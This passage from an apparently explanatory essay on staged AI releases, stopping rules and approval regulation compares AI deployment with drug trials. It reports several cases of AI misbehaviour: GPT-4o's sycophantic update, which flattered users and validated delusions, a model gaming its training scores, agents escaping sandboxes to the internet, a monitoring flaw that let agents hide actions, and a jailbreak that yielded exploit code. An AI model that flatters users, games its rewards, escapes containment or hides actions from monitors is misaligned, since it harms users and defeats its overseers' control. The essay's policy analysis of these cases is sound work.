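With Pocock's boundary, the developer needs about 353,000 users on each version, instead of 287,000, to keep an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If the update is harmful and the trial runs to the end, the larger trial leaves about 20 more people in distress. The developer can also set separate boundaries for harm and benefit, requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, as many drug trials do.

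Staying within the stopping boundary does not show that an update is safe. Twenty extra cases in the first week would not stop the trial, but they would not justify widening the release. Moving to the next stage needs its own condition, such as enough data to rule out a rise of more than one case in 10,000.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All this depends on the developer counting the right thing, which OpenAI did not do when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025.

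The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the assistant's memory and newer data. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

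OpenAI's tests on stored questions generally looked good. In A/B tests, the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they had its tone and style in mind more than flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it launched the update.

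The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model was supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation. This reduced the problem within hours. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

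OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. When success is measured by users' approval, a system can pass a stage because of a fault that users like, and testing more users only increases confidence in the wrong result. The heart drugs had looked good for a similar reason, since doctors judged them by their effect on the heartbeat rather than on survival.

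Approval is still worth measuring, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, and a broken feature will receive many of them. But developers also need a second measure that does not improve when the model flatters people, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is mistaken.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. The first promise will be the hardest to keep, because somebody will dislike almost any new version. It would be more practical to run a targeted test whenever an expert tester raises a concern in writing. In April 2025, this might have delayed the launch by a few days.

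### When people depend on what is withdrawn

Rolling back a four-day-old update to GPT-4o upset few people, but many users protested when OpenAI withdrew the model itself. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

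In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, with petitions and a campaign to keep the model. GPT-4o was also at the centre of the lawsuits over alleged harm to users, so keeping it had risks too.

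Withdrawing a system may do the most harm to the people it was already harming, because both harms come from depending on it. Doctors face this problem with drugs that patients cannot safely stop overnight, so they reduce the dose gradually. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should also plan before a trial what participants will receive after it. The 625 people who gave up ChatGPT in the experiment were less lonely on average, but most used it for practical tasks and all had volunteered. Someone who talks to it every night about a dead husband might well react differently.

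A stopping rule for an assistant needs a plan for the people already using it. If the danger is acute, the developer should end everyone's access immediately. If the harm is slow, the developer could stop admitting new users immediately and give existing ones notice, help and a way to keep their conversations. People also grow more dependent on the system over time, which is another reason for a boundary that can stop a release early.

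### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release that the developer wanted to continue. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had been sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so, received the last reply just before 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order.

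The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

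Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, although the outside expert Alex Stamos agreed with its assessment. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It objected that every current model has some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all new releases. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

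With a rule written beforehand, both sides would have known what kind of jailbreak justified a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Cancer researchers similarly grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), but they also specify in the protocol which grade stops dose increases. Anthropic says it would immediately start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify a score at which it would withdraw the model.

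### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training and testing after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | What it stopped | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and extended monitoring |
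| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Asked outside testers to commit to a list of safe practices, and built a filter that ends a test if the model tries to escape |
| Anthropic, for several weeks | The riskier training environments for unreleased models | Added a similar filter, with some environments still waiting for review at the end of August |
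| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Repaired flaws that its own agents had found, and cut off internet access |

The companies made these decisions themselves and did not name the person or body responsible in their accounts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and this requirement covered part of the work on Astra. But the two-week pause went beyond the requirement, and OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than the framework. Both companies wrote most of their conditions for restarting after they had stopped, then judged for themselves whether they had met them.

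After the August pause, OpenAI had something close to a medical stopping rule. Software monitors the models in training and tests, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

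Any such rule still depends on the people who review the alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed the software's warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in place for longer. This weakness was serious because Anthropic believes that models which learn to cheat in training become more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. The company had already acted on the problem earlier. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its scoring system, and in April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated those only after they were fixed. A reviewer from outside the company would have less reason to dismiss a warning.

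OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October. An escape attempt is much better evidence than a checklist, but it can reveal only the routes that the attacking agents are clever enough to try.

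Outsiders learned about most of this late. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 31 August. OpenAI announced the October restart three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. tbreak quoted Gina Neff of the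 University of Cambridge calling the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". That is a little harsh, since the pauses delayed valuable work, but she was right that nobody outside could check them.

### What a developer can take back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it hosted the model. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA. It gave the model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. Meta could get some copies taken down but could never recover them all.

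Withdrawing a model also does not undo its past effects. If GPT-4o encouraged someone to resign in anger, they did not get their job back when OpenAI restored the old version. An attacker who learned of a software flaw from a model still knows about it after the model is withdrawn, and the only remedy is to fix the flaw.

People may also lose skills while they rely on a system. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a comparison of colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. But if the AI caused the drop, switching it off would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never used it, at least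 until the doctors regained their skills.

Institutions recover even more slowly. A call centre that has dismissed its staff cannot rehire them in the 24 hours OpenAI needed to restore GPT-4o. Reversing a release therefore becomes less useful the longer the release goes on. At each stage gate, the developer should ask whether it has found a serious harm so far and what it could still undo if it found one a month later.

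### Modified mosquitoes

Scientists who modify mosquitoes to fight malaria have a harder version of this problem, because the insects can fly away and breed. In 2014 the World Health Organization published guidance on testing these mosquitoes, which it revised in 2021. In phase 1, researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages. In phase 2, they run small confined trials in large outdoor cages or in geographically isolated places, such as islands. In phase 3, they release mosquitoes into the open in stages and measure the effect on the mosquito population and on disease. Phase 4 is surveillance after a country has adopted the method. Between phases, researchers and authorities decide from the evidence whether to continue.

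Researchers can also control how long the modification lasts. The Target Malaria project began in Burkina Faso in 2019 by releasing about 6,400 sterile modified male mosquitoes, so the modification died with them. The release could not reduce malaria, but it gave the scientists and the authorities practice. A gene drive, by contrast, is a modification that nearly all offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. An effective gene drive could eventually spread through a whole population even from a small release, so keeping a trial small would not necessarily limit its effects. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from cages, computer models and isolated sites. When Burkina Faso's government halted the project in August 2025, Target Malaria had not released any gene drive there, so nothing it had released was designed to keep spreading.

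An AI developer could also order its releases by how hard they are to reverse, starting with the easiest. It would host a model for a long time before publishing the weights, and let an agent work inside one user's account before letting it open accounts elsewhere. A school could pilot an assistant while its teachers continued to set some work without it. However, an island trial can confine mosquitoes but not the effects of an AI system, because the island's residents read the same internet and apply for the same remote jobs as everyone else.

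### Reporting harm after release

Even careful tests before release miss problems. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Drug regulators expect this and rely on post-market surveillance to find the problems that earlier tests missed. The law has begun to require reports of the worst cases involving AI.

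The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report such an incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for these reports.

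California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the models that either law covers.

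Neither law would probably catch the distress update, because nobody could trace any of the extra cases to the assistant. American drug companies have a wider duty. Once a drug is on sale, they must report any serious and unexpected problem in a patient within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug caused it. This rule produces many irrelevant reports, but it allowed officials to suspend the RotaShield vaccine after only 15 cases. A few reports of distress would reveal much less, because distress is common.

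### Trials that continue as the model changes

An AI product may change several times while reports about it are still coming in. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a product built on a language model can pass its tests and later get worse without any change to its own code, because the supplier has updated the model or someone has edited the documents the product searches.

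In 2025, Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu proposed a type of trial for such systems in medicine, called dynamic deployment. Normally a developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and then puts it into use. In dynamic deployment, the model keeps learning from new data and user feedback while researchers continuously measure how the whole arrangement of model, staff and working routine affects patients. The proposal draws on adaptive drug trials, in which researchers change the trial as it runs according to rules they set beforehand, for example by dropping a treatment that is doing badly.

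A dynamic trial would deal with the problem of a trial outlasting the model it tests, because the result would apply to the system together with the way it changes. But a model that keeps learning from its users can also learn to please them, which is how GPT-4o became sycophantic. The outcomes used to decide whether a dynamic trial continues must therefore be different from the signals that train the model. A hospital can use deaths and readmissions, but there is no obvious equivalent for a general assistant.

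Small changes can also add up. Suppose the developer of the assistant releases five updates in a year, and each raises the share of users in distress by half a case per 10,000. Each update stays within a limit of one extra case per 10,000 when the developer compares it with the previous version, but by the end of the year 125,000 more people are in distress every week. The developer could detect the total increase by keeping about 407,000 randomly chosen users, less than a tenth of 1% of all users, on the original version all year. It would have to ask their permission and explain why their assistant would not improve during that time.

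## Deciding who authorises a release

At every stage gate, someone must review the results and decide whether the release continues. For an ordinary AI update, that person works for the developer. The decision could also go to an auditor the developer pays, an ethics board or a public authority.

### Four possible judges

Developers know their systems best and can act fastest. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without having to persuade anyone outside the company. But it had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts. A company that gets a third of an update's benefit and bears a tenth of its harm, as in the earlier example, will sometimes release when it should wait.

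An outside auditor has no stake in the product but may want the client's business again next year. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, the auditor was assigned by chance, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. The economists reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was over. The factories also cut their pollution. An audit can therefore work even if companies pay for it, provided they don't choose the auditor or set the fee.

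Ethics boards already judge research on people, but some are commercial and have the same problem as auditors. In 2009 US government investigators sent three commercial boards a made-up study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. A more basic problem is that the Common Rule tells boards not to count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. A board following this rule could ask whether the update would distress the people in the trial, but not how it would affect schools or jobs if everyone had it. Stanford University set up a separate panel in 2020 to consider these wider effects. Researchers who apply for certain grants there must first explain how they will reduce their work's risks to society.

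Only a public authority can forbid a company to sell a product. It can also act for third parties, who have no contract with the developer. But it usually knows less about the product than the company does, and may end up relying on the company's staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

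### How the FDA's power works

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a public authority has judged its test results. The United States adopted this approach for medicines after a disaster that *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

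*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that the FDA's power comes from combining a veto with required experiments. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they need the results to win approval, and the FDA can use its veto sensibly because it has those results. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers of the largest AI models to report certain test results, but no official could refuse a release because of them.

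The veto also changes how companies behave long before the FDA decides. The FDA probably sets a higher standard than a company would set for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies make most of their profit from new drugs, so even a rich company needs to keep the FDA's trust for its next application. This incentive might be even stronger for an AI developer, which has a new model to release every few months.

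Labelling is the third part of the FDA's power. A drug's label includes information from the required trials, and the FDA reviews the proposed label before it approves the drug. The trials therefore limit what the company can claim. By contrast, the developer of a general AI assistant can advertise it as a tutor or a companion without first showing that pupils learn more or that lonely people feel better. After approval, the FDA can still require further trials, change the label or remove the drug from the market.

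Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this possible for drugs. The table compares those conditions with the ones that apply to a general assistant.

| Condition | Drugs | A general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to regulate | A molecule, which the law defines | A model, its instructions, its filters and its tools, any of which may change next week |
| A clear company to regulate | The sponsor that submits the application | Clear while the developer hosts the model, but not once others adapt published weights |
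| Known, measurable harms | Mostly. Doctors have standard tests for liver damage, for example | Distress has no agreed measure, and some harms appear only with mass use |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug before testing it on people, usually in hospitals | Tests run on the developer's own servers |
| Visible development and sale | Insurers, pharmacies and doctors make secret sales difficult | A developer can use a powerful model internally without telling anyone |
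| A manageable industry and supporting professions | Doctors and statisticians help to design and enforce the rules | There are few leading developers, but no comparable profession |

Carpenter and Ezell identify four main weaknesses in the analogy. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, harms may spread from person to person, and many organisations share the work of building and deploying a system. The third is the problem of interference again, so a reviewer of AI would also need evidence about people who were not in the trial. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests. They take no position on whether approval regulation is efficient, even for drugs.

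### A certification scheme for AI models

*Certified Safe* proposes a detailed version for AI, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft.

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects at each point, and the regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
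2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up the conditions for release. The regulator lists the requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the developer may legally deploy it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

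The scheme starts before training because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the developer could use it internally, before anyone asked for permission to sell it. Agents that no customer had ever used breached Hugging Face, which supports this choice. Like a trial protocol, the scheme also sets its requirements before the results are in.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments for each of them. It also acknowledges that the amount of computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Computing power would be a particularly poor guide to the distress update, since a developer can change an assistant's manner with little extra training. To catch such updates, a regulator would need a second trigger, such as the number of users.

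In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, drew lessons from the FDA. It concluded that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale, and that developers should have to show benefits, which people often take for granted with AI. It also valued the FDA as a producer of knowledge, since the agency's demands helped to create the modern science of drug testing.

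In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA against what doctors could read in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Only the regulator had the full set of results. No public body has a similar record for AI, because developers choose which of their results to publish.

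### Registries, licences and an industry body

A registry would address selective publication without giving anyone a veto. Researchers have proposed an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the American website where medical researchers record their trials. Before a rollout, a developer would record who would receive the system, what it would measure and what result would make it stop the rollout, and it would add the results afterwards. An entry for the GPT-4o update would have shown outsiders that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, perhaps early enough for someone to object.

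Medicine offers some evidence that it helps to choose the measure of success in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only two had. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary care, but researchers probably had less room to pick a flattering result.

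A registry still needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials covered by an American reporting law had posted their results on time. Software companies also run so many A/B tests that nobody could read an entry for every one. A better registry would cover only releases where the developer has some reason to suspect serious harm, and would keep commercial details private until launch.

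In 2025 Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed that AI which does a clinician's work should need a licence, as doctors do. A new doctor passes exams, treats patients under supervision and gradually gains independence, and a medical board can later restrict or remove the licence. An AI system could likewise begin with a narrow set of tasks under a clinician's supervision. In the comparison with drug trials, the dose would then be the amount of unsupervised work the system does rather than the number of people who use it.

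The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that someone who passes a hard exam can also do easier work, but an AI model may solve a difficult case and then fail at a simple one. A model's blind spot also affects every hospital that uses the model, not just one doctor's patients. A general assistant would need many licences, or one so broad that no exam could cover it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Such a body could hire experts at private-sector salaries and change its rules quickly. But the Authority works partly because brokers generally have to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body for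 AI would leave out the developers most likely to cause trouble.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. Suppose it reviews 100 updates, and 2% of them would each do 1,000 units of harm, on the earlier scale where 1 is a week's benefit from an update. It stops 90% of the harmful updates and wrongly holds 10% of the good ones for an extra half a year. It would prevent 1,800 units of harm and lose 255 in benefits. If every update also waited six weeks for its review, the good ones would lose another 588, so the speed of the review would matter more than the good updates held by mistake. The review would still be well worth having at six weeks, but at 16 weeks total losses would slightly exceed 1,800.

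How strict the standard for release should be depends on the product. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the usual standard for drug trials, a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose. They estimated that the best figure for that disease is above 20%.

Regulators face more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When a harmful drug gets through, doctors can count the victims, journalists can find the official who signed the approval, and Congress holds hearings. People who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know it. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, but officials seldom become famous for approving a good drug early. AIDS was an exception because protesters knew which drugs they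 were waiting for. About a thousand of them surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency sped up access.

Regulators may well be too lenient when harm is diffuse, as with the distress update. The 150,000 extra people in distress each week could not tell that the update was responsible, so an official who approved it would probably never hear from them. The official would hear from the developer, and from users who wanted the new version. Critics' worry that regulators will be too cautious is reasonable when harm is easy to trace, as it would be if an agent emptied customers' bank accounts.

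### The case against approval

Opponents of approval object first to the delay. A year's review is a small part of the decades a drug may stay on sale, but most AI models are out of date within a year. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that President Trump postponed an early draft of his June 2026 order on AI because he feared it would hinder the United States in its competition with China. Supporters can answer that the law could set a deadline for the regulator, limit the review to the most dangerous systems and allow a small release during the review. Foreign developers would also need approval to sell in the same country, which would protect domestic companies from losing customers at home but would not slow a foreign army or stop people from downloading a foreign model.

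Requiring approval may also protect large companies from competition. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, and the trials cost far more. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters of approval regulation for AI, which opponents may take as a sign that it would favour large companies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may even depend on there being few companies to watch. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Training a leading model already cost over $100 million in 2024, so a fee of a few million dollars would not be what kept newcomers out. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls each year, so a small company may eventually build a system that needs review.

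In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish a model may conflict with freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the government's licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A regulator that measured hacking ability or rates of distress would have a stronger legal position than one that judged opinions. The risk that a regulator would judge opinions is real, since China's rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

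The hardest objection is that there is no agreed definition of "safe" for a general assistant. Regulators can approve a dangerous drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease. An assistant can help one person with algebra and worsen another's delusions, and no label can restrict it to algebra. Supporters can reply that the FDA also began without a full definition. According to Carpenter and Ezell, its standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental design. This is a fair reply if standards have decades to develop, but a regulator who must judge a model next month would need a narrower test. The regulator could approve specific permissions, such as spending money, or forbid a release that raises one measured harm above a fixed limit.

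Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries are subject to both approval and liability, so a country need not choose between them. Some opponents of approval would rely on lawsuits instead, but lawsuits do little about harm that nobody can trace to its cause.

### Approval without trials: AI medical devices

AI tools for diagnosis already need the FDA's permission, but few of them have been through anything like a phase 3 trial. Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market between 2015 and 2020, and reported in 2021 that the makers had tested 126 of them only on data from past patients. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues found reports of clinical studies for 505 of 903 AI devices, and only 12 of those 505 had a randomised trial.

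The law only requires makers of most AI medical devices to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which they can often do by running it on stored scans. This may be enough for software that measures a tumour as accurately as an earlier program did, but not for a tool that changes what doctors do, because nobody learns whether patients fare better. If a legislature gave an agency a veto over AI releases without saying what experiments it should demand, developers might similarly submit benchmark scores for the agency to compare with those of the previous model.

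### The rules in December 2026

No major government has an agency that regulates AI as the FDA regulates drugs, although several can block a release in some circumstances. The table covers the main rules in the United States, the European Union and China.

| Rule or body | Can it block a release? | Does it require evidence about population-wide effects? | Does the public see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
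| US executive order of June 2026 | No. Developers take part voluntarily | No. It covers hacking ability | No. The benchmark is classified |
| US export controls | Yes, as with Claude Fable 5 | No | The government need not publish any |
| CAISSI, the US federal testing centre | No | No | Not at present |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No | It contains no commitment to publish the audits |
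| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Developers' safety plans, but not all test results |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Yes, for that use | No | It requires no tests |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Yes, mainly after release | Partly. The largest developers must assess risks to society, but need not run trials | Summaries at most |
| China's rules for public AI services | Yes, before release | No. Officials examine the model's answers | A list of approved services, without test results |

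### The United States

President Trump signed his executive order on 2 June, about two weeks after postponing a draft that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls nearly identical. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order sets no review for the later release to the public.

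The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Yet within the month, officials were approving the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol one by one. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. The August framework remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what it requires of developers. It exempts some open models, whose weights anyone can download. Reviews of these models would be harder to enforce because many come from abroad, but reviewing them before release is more valuable because developers cannot withdraw them afterward.

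The government's real power to block a release came from export controls, which it used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. This gave it a veto without the other parts of approval regulation, because the law had not required Anthropic to run any particular experiment and the company had no published standard to meet.

The body best suited to setting such a standard, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weak position. Until the autumn it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump ordered the government on 29 September to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. Edwards (2026)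 reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff could see what the models were capable of.

NDTV reports that Chris Fall has since resigned as the centre's director after three months, and that his predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted less than a week. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will shape the centre's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money. It has $10 million a year, about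 an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISSI's staff can ask a company questions but, unlike FDA reviewers, cannot hold up a release until the company answers.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Under the four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI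 accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or name a single method of testing.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord nonbinding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details:

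- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

So the auditors will be under contract a month before the companies must have minimum standards for them to check. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and have themselves stressed the need to develop standards for the audits. The Gujarat experiment suggests that having someone other than the company choose the auditor and set the fee would be a cheap improvement.

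States have passed binding laws on AI, but few of these laws can stop a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include that ban. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as paperwork. The Illinois law probably does not cover an assistant that people merely confide in, even if they use it much as they would a therapist.

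Congress could override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill in June that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

### The European Union and China

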